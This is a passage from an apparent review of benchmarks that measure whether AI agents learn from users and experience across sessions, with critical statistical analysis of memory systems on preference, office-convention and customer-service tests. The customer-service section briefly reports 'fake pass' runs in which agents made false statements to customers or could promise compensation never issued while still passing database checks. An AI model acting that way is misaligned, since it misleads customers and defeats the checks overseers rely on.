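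For Llama-3.3-70B, Mehri and colleagues also plotted the difference between the runs with and without memory at each of the 20 sessions. Effort and length fell fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off towards the last ten, as one would expect when the user has only three wishes and states them outright. The gain in task success also tended to rise, but unevenly, and it was close to zero in some sessions. Each point on the curve compares 500 sessions with memory to 500 without. If those sessions are independent, chance alone would typically move the difference by about three percentage points, so the dips don't necessarily mean the system forgot anything.

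Mem0 raised Llama-3.3-70B's success by 1.49 points, compared with 4.60 for the reflection notes. Mem0 tended to store facts from the problems, while the notes described how the user liked to work. The reflection prompt gives the system an advantage by stating that the user has preferences and enforces them.

Giving the model its old transcripts instead of notes lowered its task success. On MedQA, success fell from 45.8% to 44.1% with the full history but rose to 50.0% with reflection. Agents with the full history often gave incoherent replies, though newer models that handle long inputs better may not. Mehri and colleagues write that their notes beat the transcripts on every measure. On LogiQA, however, users had to insist slightly less often when the system reread the last three sessions (1.68 times) than when it used notes (1.89).

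### A user who ignores correct help

The oracle in this test gets the same description of the preferences that the simulated user gets. The oracle and two simpler set-ups together show where Llama-3.3-70B loses points. The table averages the published results over the five problem sets.

| Set-up | Task success | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model gets the problem directly | 66.7% | – |
| User has no preferences | 62.3% | – |
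| User has preferences, system has no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| Same user, oracle | 46.3% | 1.61 |
| Same user, system with reflection notes | 46.4% | 1.96 |

Adding three preferences lowers the system's success rate by 20 points, far more than having to talk to a user does. On MedQA, the rate drops from 80.5% to 45.8%, although the model's medical knowledge is unchanged.

Much of this drop comes from a rule in the simulation. The user's prompt calls the preferences "NON-NEGOTIABLE" and says that until a reply complies, the user may not add anything to the draft answer, answer further questions or end the session. If the system gives a correct diagnosis in four sentences to a user who wants three, the user leaves the draft unchanged and uses a turn to ask for a shorter version. A system that has learned the preference loses fewer of its ten turns this way. Because of this rule, task success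 partly reflects preference learning and can rise even if the system's medical reasoning and explanations are no better.

Mehri and colleagues accept that real users may get something useful from a reply that breaks their preferences, but say that the rule helps isolate how well a system follows those preferences. Citing research on learning, they also argue that people find it harder to understand and apply information in a form that doesn't suit them. The rule makes sense for testing whether the system has learned the user's wishes, but it makes the test much weaker evidence that learning those wishes helps people solve more problems.

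The rule may not account for the whole drop, because some preferences also make solutions harder to explain. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having a more tolerant simulated user read the same replies and write its own draft.

The tie between the oracle and the reflection notes is also hard to interpret. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the notes contain more than the oracle's short descriptions, such as when a preference applies and how to satisfy it. But users had to correct the oracle less often on all five problem sets, so the notes didn't make the system more compliant. Users still had to correct the oracle 1.6 times per session, even though it knew their preferences from the start. Following instructions consistently seems to be a bigger obstacle here than finding out what the user wants.

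### Nineteen people, three sessions at a time

Mehri and colleagues repeated a short version of the experiment with 19 volunteers from a university, all with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each person completed four series of three sessions. Two series used only coding tasks, and two used a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. For each type, one series was with memory and one without. The study took about an hour and a half per person. The table shows average conversation lengths and average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

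| Measure | Tasks | Session 1, memory | Session 1, no memory | Session 3, memory | Session 3, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Coding | 7.95 | 9.68 | 6.26 | 10.05 |
| Length | Mixed | 7.68 | 8.68 | 4.68 | 7.05 |
| Follows preferences | Coding | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 2.63 |
| Follows preferences | Mixed | 2.74 | 2.79 | 4.47 | 2.74 |
| Satisfaction | Coding | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 2.63 |
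| Satisfaction | Mixed | 3.63 | 3.37 | 4.26 | 2.53 |

By the third session, people clearly preferred the system with memory. Most of the difference in satisfaction came from people growing more annoyed with the system without memory. On coding tasks, satisfaction rose by about half a point with memory and fell by more than a point without it. Some of the difference in length existed before either system had anything to remember.

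The study supports the claim that people like a system that remembers what they asked for. It can't test the simulation's central rule, because the researchers assigned the preferences and told participants to make sure the system followed them, in effect giving them the simulated user's role. People with their own preferences might ignore small violations and use the answer anyway. The published results cover conversation length and opinions, but not whether participants solved more problems. After every session, participants also answered a survey question about how well the system had remembered their preferences, which made the study's purpose easy to guess.

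Participants said that relying on the learned preferences worked less well than restating them within a session. Some also found the system less personal when the type of task changed, but by session 3 the ratings were higher for mixed tasks than for coding. Mixed tasks came with fewer and more general preferences, which were probably easier to follow.

### What to measure when the user has preferences

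A later experiment suggests that task success is a poor measure of preference learning. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) ran 60 user profiles from MultiSessionCollab, averaging 43 preferences each, through 60 sessions each of mathematics and coding tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, task success was 54.3% without memory and 54.4% with reflection notes, but the notes reduced users' writing from 233 tokens per session to 208.

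Hao and colleagues' own method, VARS, stores preferences as short rules. It also keeps a numerical profile of each user to decide which rules to retrieve, and adjusts the profile according to words such as "thanks" or "redo" in the user's next message. VARS reached 55.2% success with 194 user tokens. Its lead over reflection in task success could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), but the saving in user tokens is less likely to be (p = 0.02, in a one-sided test for improvement). Hao and colleagues argue that the user's effort is more informative than task success, which depends mostly on the model's ability.

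Measuring user effort can also mislead. Plain retrieval had the lowest effort, at 188 tokens, but 44% of its sessions ran out of turns before the user was finished, compared with 29% without memory. Hao and colleagues found that some of its users disengaged early, and users who give up write less. Token counts also don't distinguish a friendly question from a repeated complaint. Experimenters therefore need to report effort alongside success and unfinished sessions.

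The reverse can happen when several users share a system's memory. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) reports that pooling lessons across users can raise task success while the system loses information about how each person wants the work done.

A test can also measure directly whether the system makes the choice a user would want. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test with four simulated users based on renamed characters from two television comedies. Each user has 28 preferences, 14 for work and 14 for private life, such as how much the assistant should do without asking. Over 99 sessions spread across four simulated months, users reveal these preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does, and software checks block any message that names a preference outright. The assistant then has to make choices in test sessions. Its score is the share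 of choices that match the user's preferences, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone rejecting a correct answer.

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time. Averaged over four models, assistants without memory scored 49.6%. Assistants using the memory systems Mem0 and MemOS, or plain retrieval, all scored about 50%, so they had learned almost nothing useful from months of contact with the user. Assistants with a plain text file as memory, which they reread in full, scored 59.2%, 9.6 points higher than those without memory (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). An oracle scored close to 100%.

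Li and colleagues checked what information the assistants had when they chose. The three systems that search their memory had retrieved a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the text file. In two cases they examined closely, the stores did contain the preference. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder. Plain retrieval later found the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant chose to send reminders freely. These systems search for text similar to the user's latest message, so they tend to find text on the same topic and can miss a complaint about being interrupted, which can matter in any conversation.

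The text file had a weakness similar to that of Gao and colleagues' summaries. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, assistants with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants without memory. Assistants with the file often remembered a preference but applied it at work when it belonged at home, or the reverse.

The oracle's replies also didn't always follow its correct choices. For five of the preferences, including short answers and hidden reasoning, they did so only about 60% of the time, and the oracle tended to keep explaining instead.

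### Forty-four workdays of corrections

A returning user can also have working rules, like the warehouse's photo rule, as well as preferences, like a taste for short replies. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaClaw-Bench, a series of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, split into a 30-day part with 346 questions and a 14-day part with 588. The system edits files, fills in records and answers questions about procedure. Each new request includes the result of the previous one as corrective feedback. Automatic checks grade the files, so this user is closer to a script than to a model playing a role.

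The rules are office conventions, such as making a backup before changing a file, writing times in a standard format and starting file names with the date. Xia and colleagues' system, MetaClaw, has a language model turn failures into short instructions, then retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. In one example, GPT-5.2 failed a task on day 19 because it overwrote a project file without a backup. With an instruction learned on day 2, it made the backup and passed.

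| Model and method | 30-day part | 14-day part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with learned instructions | 44.0% | 49.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with learned instructions | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with instructions and weight training | 40.6% | 39.6% |

Learned instructions helped both models in both parts, but the smallest gain, 2.9 points for GPT-5.2, was only about ten questions out of 346. The instructions also helped Kimi-K2.5 finish whole jobs in the 14-day part, where the file tasks mainly test the conventions. The share of tasks that passed every check rose from 18.2% to 33.8%. In the 30-day part, where one step more often affects another, that share stayed at 2.0% with the instructions alone and rose to 16.5% when Xia and colleagues also trained the model's weights.

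Accuracy fell over the 30 days in every version, from above 50% on many early days to below 30% on most late ones, because the tasks got harder. The learning system's advantage over the same model without learning was largest in the middle of the month and disappeared towards the end. Xia and colleagues caution that they made up the tasks to simulate real use, so the size of the gains may not carry over to real work.

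Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple ran the 30-day part on a much larger scale in *SCLATE* (2026). Their software runs existing agents on a simulated clock that skips idle time, so a month of work takes about six hours. They combined ten models with three harnesses, Claude Code, Hermes and Codex. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads. Each harness has built-in memory, and the team added Mem0, Hindsight and GBrain, which are separate memory systems, to some of them. The table averages the published scores over the ten models.

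| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% | – |
| Built-in | 60.6% | 64.6% | 57.4% |
| Built-in and Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% | – |
| Built-in and Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% | – |
| Built-in and GBrain | 66.8% | – | – |

In all 70 possible comparisons, the same model and harness scored higher with memory than without it. Each combination ran only once, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a consistent result. The gains are much larger than most in MemoryBench. The models here are stronger, and the same few conventions keep coming up, and the system is corrected whenever it breaks one.

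The effect of the choice of memory system is less clear. In 11 of 50 comparisons, eight of them with Hermes, scores were lower with an added memory system than with the built-in memory alone. The best choice also varied by model. Adding Mem0 to Claude Code raised Haiku-4.5 from 46.0% to 69.7%, while adding it to Hermes lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 71.4% to 63.3%. With one run each, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Jung and colleagues conclude that experimenters should test the model, the harness and the memory together.

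The runs without memory were not true resets, because the harnesses could still search transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini-3.7F used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, while no other model used more than 1.6%. It also had the highest scores in these runs, 63.9% with Claude Code and 73.4% with Hermes. Comparing its scores with and without memory therefore probably understates how much it gained from experience.

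Jung and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the first 20 days and tested it on the last ten. Its accuracy rose in all six combinations of harness and memory, and in five the gain was 7.6 to 11.8 points. The two combinations with no memory system gained 7.6 and 10.1 points, so much of the improvement must have come from doing the work better rather than from using memory better.

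### When the user's life changes

A system with memory can keep acting on preferences that the user no longer holds. In MemPABench, five of each user's preferences change after an event, such as the assistant doing something that the user regretted. Assistants with the text file made the right choice both before and after the change in only 25.4% of cases, though this was more than twice the 11.2% for assistants without memory.

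*AMemGym* focuses on this kind of change. It has 20 simulated users whose circumstances, such as experience, habits and plans, change over ten periods because of life events. The users mention the new facts in passing while talking to the assistant about other things. At the start and after each period, the assistant answers the same ten multiple-choice questions per user, such as requests for advice. The right answers depend on the user's current situation, so they can change between periods.

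To separate memory from general ability, the test compares each score S with random guessing and with the same model when it gets the user's current circumstances directly:

memory score = (S − S_random) / (S_perfect − S_random)

This measure resembles normalized gain, but its baseline is guessing rather than a reset run. All the models scored above 80% on the questions when they were given the facts directly. When they had to rely on the conversation, most fell below half of that level as the conversation grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 had a memory score of 0.34, and GPT-4.1 had 0.24. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.20 when it reread the whole conversation and 0.29 with the best memory design in the main comparison.

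The test also shows where memory fails. After each period, the assistant must answer a direct question about each fact about the user. If it knows all the relevant facts and still answers another question wrongly, it has failed to use them. If it didn't know a fact even just after the user mentioned it, it failed to write it down. If it knew the fact then but not later, it failed to read it back. Failures to write and to read became more common as the conversations grew longer. Saving only selected information in an external store reduced failures to use facts, but some facts were then lost or never found.

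The results also support *AMemGym*'s case for on-policy testing. The memory design that ranked first when each system held its own conversations ranked fourth when all the systems read the same conversations, held by GPT-4.1.

Like LoCoMo, this test mostly gives no feedback on answers, so a good score shows that the assistant keeps its information about the user current but doesn't show that it learns from its mistakes. *AcCoRD* (2026) found a related weakness within single sessions, where five frontier models struggled with preferences that emerged or changed partway through.

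A smaller experiment in *AMemGym* did add feedback. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions that tell an assistant what to save. The memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197 when the model saw the test questions, the assistant's answers and the correct answers, but it rose just as much when the model saw only the questions. The correct answers reduced failures to write facts down from 29% to 26%, but failures to use those facts became more common. Knowing which topics would come up was enough to produce the whole improvement, so the experiment gives no evidence that the assistant benefited overall from learning which of its answers were wrong.

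## Simulated customers, patients and negotiating partners

An AI assistant that handles returns serves most customers only once, so what it learns from one has to help with other people and other orders. It must learn how to do the job rather than what one person likes. Most tests of this kind of learning use simulated customers of shops, airlines and phone companies, because a program can check whether the assistant did the job in these settings.

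### A customer, a database and a written policy

In τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, much of the difficulty comes from having to follow a written policy. In one airline task, a customer is furious about a delayed flight and demands compensation, but refuses to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows the system to offer a certificate for a delay only after it has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the reservation. The system should therefore explain the rule and make no changes to the database.

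Checking the database at the end of each task, as τ-bench does, catches mistakes that may not show in the conversation. In one example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a recent test of agents that run business software, an agent gave a correct reply and made the required calls in the right order, but processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

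The check can't catch errors that don't change the database. An agent that offers the angry passenger a certificate and never issues it can still pass. In *MemComposer*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two small models each review their own successful practice runs, and labelled a run a "fake pass" if the review found a critical error, such as a false statement to the customer. By this measure, half of the smaller model's stored successful airline runs were fake passes, though a model that small is not a very reliable reviewer.

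*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, for example to change settings on a phone. Both benchmarks normally start every task afresh, so on their own they don't test learning. But τ²-bench has official training and test splits, so a system can practise on the training tasks and then take the test tasks with its memory frozen. The splits have 74 training and 40 test tasks in retail, 30 and 20 in airline, and 74 and 40 in telecom.

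Some of the tasks contain errors, and *ARGUS* (2026) uses a corrected version called τ³-Bench. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, left out the airline domain because of wrong reference answers. They also describe a faulty retail tool that gives every item the price and options of the last one when an agent exchanges several items in one call. Two equally good agents can therefore get different grades because they listed the items in a different order.

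### The chance of succeeding every time

An assistant that handles a kettle return correctly three times out of four will still annoy a lot of customers. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. If a system succeeded in c of n trials,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. For a task solved in three of four trials:

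- pass^1 = 3/4 = 0.75
- pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs avoid the failed trial
- pass^4 = 0/1 = 0, because the only group of four includes the failure

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With four trials, each task's pass^4 can only be 0 or 1. A task with a true success rate of 75% would get a 1 about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so pass^4 is a rough measure unless there are many tasks.

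Like intraclass correlation, pass^k depends on whether the same tasks fail every time. With an average success rate of 75%, pass^4 is 0.75 if they do and about 0.32 if every task has the same chance of success. Real systems fall in between. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but in the later round it failed 15 tasks it had solved in the earlier one and solved 15 it had failed. Over three rounds, it averaged 85.5% and solved 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

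### Choosing which past cases to show

Xie and colleagues tested memory on all three official test splits with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model first attempted every training task eight times, with GLM-4.7 as the customer. It then reviewed each attempt with the reference solution in view and described what had gone wrong and what the agent should have done. The simulated customers provided practice, but much of the teaching came from the reference solutions, which a real returns desk wouldn't have.

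The memory holds up to two cases per training task, each with the full transcript and its review. For a new customer, a search finds the ten cases with the most similar opening messages. MemComposer, a separately trained copy of the language model, reads short versions of all ten, then selects and orders the ones to show the agent. To train it, Xie and colleagues had it propose eight selections for each training request and ran eight conversations with each selection. Training made selections that led to more successes more likely and left the agent's weights unchanged.

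All methods used the same simulated customer, the same memory and the same ten candidates, with four trials per test task. The table shows percentages averaged over the three domains. Memento and MemRL both use results to learn which cases are useful. Xie and colleagues adapted both methods to a fixed memory, so the comparison doesn't test the full MemRL system.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, pass^1 | Qwen3-4B, pass^4 | Ministral-3-8B, pass^1 | Ministral-3-8B, pass^4 |
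|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 33.5 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Most similar cases | 44.4 | 20.0 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| MemRL | 44.6 | 17.5 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Memento | 45.0 | 26.7 | 57.7 | 34.2 |
| MemComposer | 50.8 | 32.5 | 63.5 | 40.0 |

Simply showing the most similar cases produced about two thirds of MemComposer's gain in average success. Plain retrieval did much the same in Zhang and colleagues' tests of MemRL. The next table shows MemComposer's lead in pass^1 over each other method, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

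| Compared with | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 17.3 (9.2 to 25.6) | 21.0 (12.3 to 30.0) |
| Most similar cases | 6.5 (0.2 to 13.1) | 6.7 (0.2 to 13.3) |
| MemRL | 6.3 (−0.4 to 12.7) | 4.6 (−1.0 to 10.4) |
| Memento | 5.9 (−0.8 to 12.7) | 5.8 (−1.3 to 12.9) |

A hundred test tasks are enough to show that these agents did better with memory than without it, but too few to show that MemComposer beats MemRL or Memento for either model alone. Xie and colleagues found significant leads over both methods when they pooled the two models' results, but they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The evidence from single domains is weaker still. For example, Ministral's airline pass^4 doubled from 10% to 20%, but that is a rise from two tasks to four out of 20.

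The intervals come from resampling the test tasks, so they don't include variation from building a new memory or retraining MemComposer.

The comparison with the strongest statistical support also has a problem, because training and test tasks can involve the same customer and even the same order. In one test task, a customer called Lei Wilson wants to exchange a laptop. In a stored case, the same customer exchanges two laptops, including this one. That attempt failed because the agent promised a refund of $121.56 when the customer owed $107.09, but the transcript contains the exact database call that the test task needs. The agent succeeded in none of four trials without memory and in all four with only this case in memory.

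That is closer to looking up an answer than to learning how exchanges work. As Xie and colleagues point out, every memory method had access to the same overlapping cases, so the comparisons between those methods are fair. But the agent without memory did not have that access, so the gains of 17 and 21 points may overstate how much the agents would improve with new customers. An experimenter could test this by removing every stored case that shares a customer with a test task.

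The order of the cases also affected the small models' results. When Xie and colleagues kept MemComposer's selections but sorted them by similarity or length, success fell by 3.8 to 8.5 points. In one retail task, the same five cases led to four successes in MemComposer's order and none when sorted by similarity. Selection still mattered when the cases were better. Given the five most similar cases, Qwen3-4B did about as well on retail with a memory built by the much stronger GPT-5.4 as with its own. Selecting the cases with MemComposer instead raised its average pass^4 over retail and airline by 7.5 points. It isn't known whether a leading model would need this kind of help.

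### Practice before the first customer arrives

An agent in a new shop has no training tasks and no answer key. Edy and colleagues tested whether it could still build a useful memory by practising on tasks that other language models make up. In their system, Daedalus, an "explorer" tries out the environment, proposes a task with conditions for success, and completes it to show it is possible. A "solver" then attempts the task, and a third model judges the result.

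After a failure, another model reads the transcript and writes a general tip, and the solver tries again with the tip in its input. The model that writes the tip is told that the attempt failed, but not which condition the solver missed. Daedalus keeps the tip if the solver then succeeds three times in a row, and stops after eight failures. The explorer revises tasks that turn out too easy or too hard. After the last practice session, a model merges all the accepted tips into one list, which the agent gets in full at the start of every test task.

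Edy and colleagues used only the 40 retail test tasks from τ²-bench, because the telecom tasks would have required simulating the customer's tools during practice. GPT-5.4-mini was the agent, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. They built one memory per method and ran each system five times. The table shows percentages, plus or minus one standard error.

| Memory | Practice tasks | Average success | pass^5 |
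|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 ± 1.6 | 22.5 ± 6.6 |
| Preping | Self-made | 60.0 ± 1.8 | 25.0 ± 6.9 |
| Daedalus | Self-made | 67.5 ± 2.5 | 37.5 ± 7.8 |
| Daedalus's tip-testing loop | Official | 70.0 ± 3.6 | 35.0 ± 7.5 |
| ExpeL | Official | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 37.5 ± 7.8 |
| ACE | Official | 70.5 ± 3.8 | 37.5 ± 7.8 |

Daedalus gained 10 points and did about as well as methods that practised on the official training tasks. The standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points for its gain, but the standard errors for average success seem to reflect only differences between runs on the same 40 tasks. By the earlier noise calculation, 10 points is about the smallest difference that could be distinguished from noise on a fresh set of 40 tasks, so the gain probably holds beyond these tasks.

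Pass^5 rose from nine tasks to 15. If memory added six tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If it added seven and lost one, the figure would be 7%. Daedalus, ExpeL and ACE differ by far too little for this test to rank them.

The same study's larger test, on 168 AppWorld tasks with no simulated customer, gives firmer evidence. Daedalus raised average success on those tasks from 44.3% to 60.2%. On 70 business-software tasks, average success rose from 31.7% to 36.0%, which could easily be chance. ReasoningBank's published gains mostly disappeared in Ye and colleagues' reruns. In this study, it gained 6.5 points on the retail tasks and lost 12.6 on the business-software tasks.

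Failed attempts seem to make the tips useful. In AppWorld, tips from exploring the apps, without a solver attempting tasks, lowered the success rate to between 36% and 39%. Adding the solver's attempts raised it to 54.5%, and also testing each tip before keeping it raised it to 59.0%.

Testing the tips does not reliably screen out useless ones, though. Edy and colleagues retested 81 AppWorld tasks with accepted tips and found that the solver succeeded 66.7% of the time without the tip and 77.0% with it, a gain of 10.3 points (95% interval 2.1 to 18.5), so the tips help on average. But a solver with a two-thirds chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row about 30% of the time. Since the loop allows eight failures, a solver that has failed once and gets only useless tips after that would still get an accepted tip in about 91% of cases.

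Daedalus also practised far more than the competing systems. On AppWorld, it built its memory from 1,225 attempts, while ACE used 90 and scored almost the same (60.5%).

### Larger tests with less detail

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, used τ²-bench with their own split of 20 training and 254 test tasks. BREW turns lessons from past attempts into short documents, one per concept, and tries different versions to find those that lead to correct results and are easy to retrieve. It can also learn from a failed attempt by inventing a task for which the same actions would have been right.

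With the model o4-mini, success rose from 56.63% without memory to 62.50% with BREW. Two existing memory systems, Cognee and A-Mem, scored 57.71% and 52.69%. A-Mem had matched BREW on the training tasks but made the agent worse on new ones, which a test on the training tasks alone would have missed. Kirtania and colleagues suggest that A-Mem stores attempts almost word for word, which misleads the agent when a new case differs in one condition.

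BREW reports a gain of 5.87 points but no confidence interval. If each version attempted the 254 tasks once, an unpaired 95% interval would run from about −3 to 14 points. Pairing the results by task would narrow it, but perhaps not enough to exclude zero.

Also, none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of the stated 254 test tasks. The scores for no memory, Cognee and A-Mem correspond exactly to 158, 161 and 147 out of 279, which is about the size of the whole benchmark. If the scores include the 20 training tasks, some of the gain may come from tasks that BREW had practised. Averaging over domains or runs could also explain the mismatch.

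Companies have started to build larger tests for this purpose. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes 450 tasks with simulated customers, which are split equally between travel, customer support and shopping, according to the software guide, *STATE-Bench* (2026). Each customer has a simple personality trait, such as impatience, and follows detailed rules about what to reveal and when. Every task runs five times. Besides average success and pass^5, the benchmark reports the cost per task and a language model's rating of how well the agent treated the customer. To test learning, it supplies records of practice runs and lets a memory system add its lessons to the agent's input.

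Without memory, GPT-5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and only about 30% of the travel tasks in all five runs. The only learning result is in Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026), which announces a new feature of the company's own memory product and reports "about a 5% improvement" on STATE-Bench and τ-bench. This is too vague to count as evidence that the agent learned, because the announcement doesn't give the number of test tasks or a confidence interval, or say whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points. For the travel tasks, it could mean that the share completed in all five runs rose from 30% to 31.5% or to 35%.

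Microsoft expects memory to narrow the gap between average success and pass^5 by making agents more consistent. So far there is little sign of this. In the retail test of Daedalus, the gap shrank from 35 points to 30. With MemComposer, it shrank from 19.3 to 18.3 points for Qwen3-4B and grew from 20 to 23.5 for Ministral-3-8B. Memory increased the number of tasks that agents solved on every attempt, but mostly because their average success rose.

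### Earlier experiments with bargaining and medicine

Researchers tried having language models learn from simulated people before these customer-service tests existed. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had two models haggle over the price of a balloon, one as the buyer and one as the seller. A third model, the critic, gave one player advice. That player then bargained again with the earlier conversation and the advice in its input. The researchers measured success by the price of the deal.

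Some versions of GPT and Claude got better prices after feedback, while weaker models misunderstood the rules or couldn't use the advice. Over several rounds, the stronger models kept improving their prices but also ran a higher risk of losing the deal, so price alone can be misleading. Suppose a seller who paid $8 for a balloon first closes nine deals out of ten at $14, then learns to hold out for more and closes six out of ten at $16. The average sale price rises, but the profit from ten negotiations falls from $54 to $48.

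The design also doesn't show what the player learned. The player received the advice together with a record of the previous round, so testing whether the advice mattered would require a version without the critic. A player that bargains over the same balloon every time may also learn a good opening price for balloons rather than how to bargain. The customer-service tests improve on this design by fixing the correct outcome in advance and using different tasks for practice and testing.

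*Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used language models to play patients, nurses and doctors, and generated the patients' illnesses from medical knowledge bases. The doctor agents kept records of cases they had handled correctly and drew lessons from their mistakes, with no change to their weights. They became more accurate as they treated more simulated patients. After about 10,000 patients, a doctor agent correctly answered 93.06% of a set of questions on respiratory diseases from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. A 2025 revision extended the exam test beyond respiratory diseases and reported better results than other medical agents.

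The exam questions didn't come from the simulation, so they tested the doctor agent on new material. But they covered only part of a doctor's job, because an exam question lists the symptoms and possible answers, while a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. We also can't tell from the exam score whether the agent needed to treat patients to improve. The simulated cases came from medical knowledge bases, so the stored records may have helped mainly by putting textbook facts into the model's input. The right comparison would be a doctor agent with the same knowledge bases but no patients.

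## Task sequences run with memory and with memory wiped

Most of the customer-service tests let an agent practise first and then freeze its memory, while an agent in everyday use keeps learning as it works. Several studies from 2026 come closer to everyday use by running a system through the same series of tasks twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task. The feedback comes mostly from an environment or a grader, such as a database error, a pot lost to a poker opponent, or a score from a program. These studies therefore test whether systems learn from experience, but leave open whether they learn from users, whose complaints are usually vaguer than an error message.

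### Six series with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, the source of the gain measure, has 301 tasks in six series. Asawa and colleagues designed each series around facts that a system can learn only by working through its tasks.

| Series | Tasks | What the system does | What it can discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews | Obscure names and odd formats |
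| Software | 19 | Fixes reported problems in one codebase | How the code is laid out |
| Radio | 90 | Maps which channels are in use | Transmitters that often go silent |
| Medicine | 20 | Estimates patient survival across studies | How each study defines its data |
| Poker | 120 | Plays hands against one opponent | Weaknesses in a fixed strategy |
| Sales | 12 | Forecasts a furniture chain's sales | Growth patterns of each store |

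Every series has to meet three conditions. Scores must start well below the maximum, so the hidden facts can't be ones that models already know from training. The tasks must share those facts without stating them outright. Early tasks must produce feedback, such as failed tests or error messages, that helps with later ones. Questions strung together from an existing test don't meet these conditions, because test designers usually choose questions that are largely unrelated. Two or three specialists also reviewed each series to judge whether the work was realistic and whether early discoveries would help later.

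In the database series, a system can make the useful discovery that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. Notes that reduced the number of queries needed for question 15 can now cause mistakes, and a good learner has to notice this and discard them. Asawa and colleagues often saw leading models keep relying on mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

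The radio series requires a simpler kind of learning. Transmitters fall silent for long stretches, and the system has to report every channel, including the silent ones. In a reset run, it can report only what the current scan shows. A system that keeps its memory can therefore gain a lot just by listing what it has already seen, which is closer to recall than to learning from mistakes.

### What twelve systems gained

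Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory, running nearly all of them five times on every series. Besides the full-history baseline, the designs include a notepad, where the model writes notes that it sees at the next step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and summarises the older parts when space runs short. The table shows normalized gain with 95% intervals, and the cost of one run through all six series.

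| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
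| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

None of these intervals includes zero, so all eleven systems did better with their memory than without it. This is some of the firmest evidence that leading models can learn from experience without changes to their weights. The intervals cover only variation between runs, though, and a different choice of six series could give different averages.

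The best system closed only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, and the gains came from a few series. Sonnet 4.6 with full history showed its clearest gains in sales and radio, and barely visible ones in software, medicine and poker. In the database series, the reset run often scored zero on a question and the memory run rarely did, so memory helped mainly by preventing failures. Claude Code had a normalized gain of 65.1% in sales and 43.6% in the database series, and these two series account for about three quarters of its average gain. No system found the hidden structure of the medical series, though the specialists thought it was learnable.

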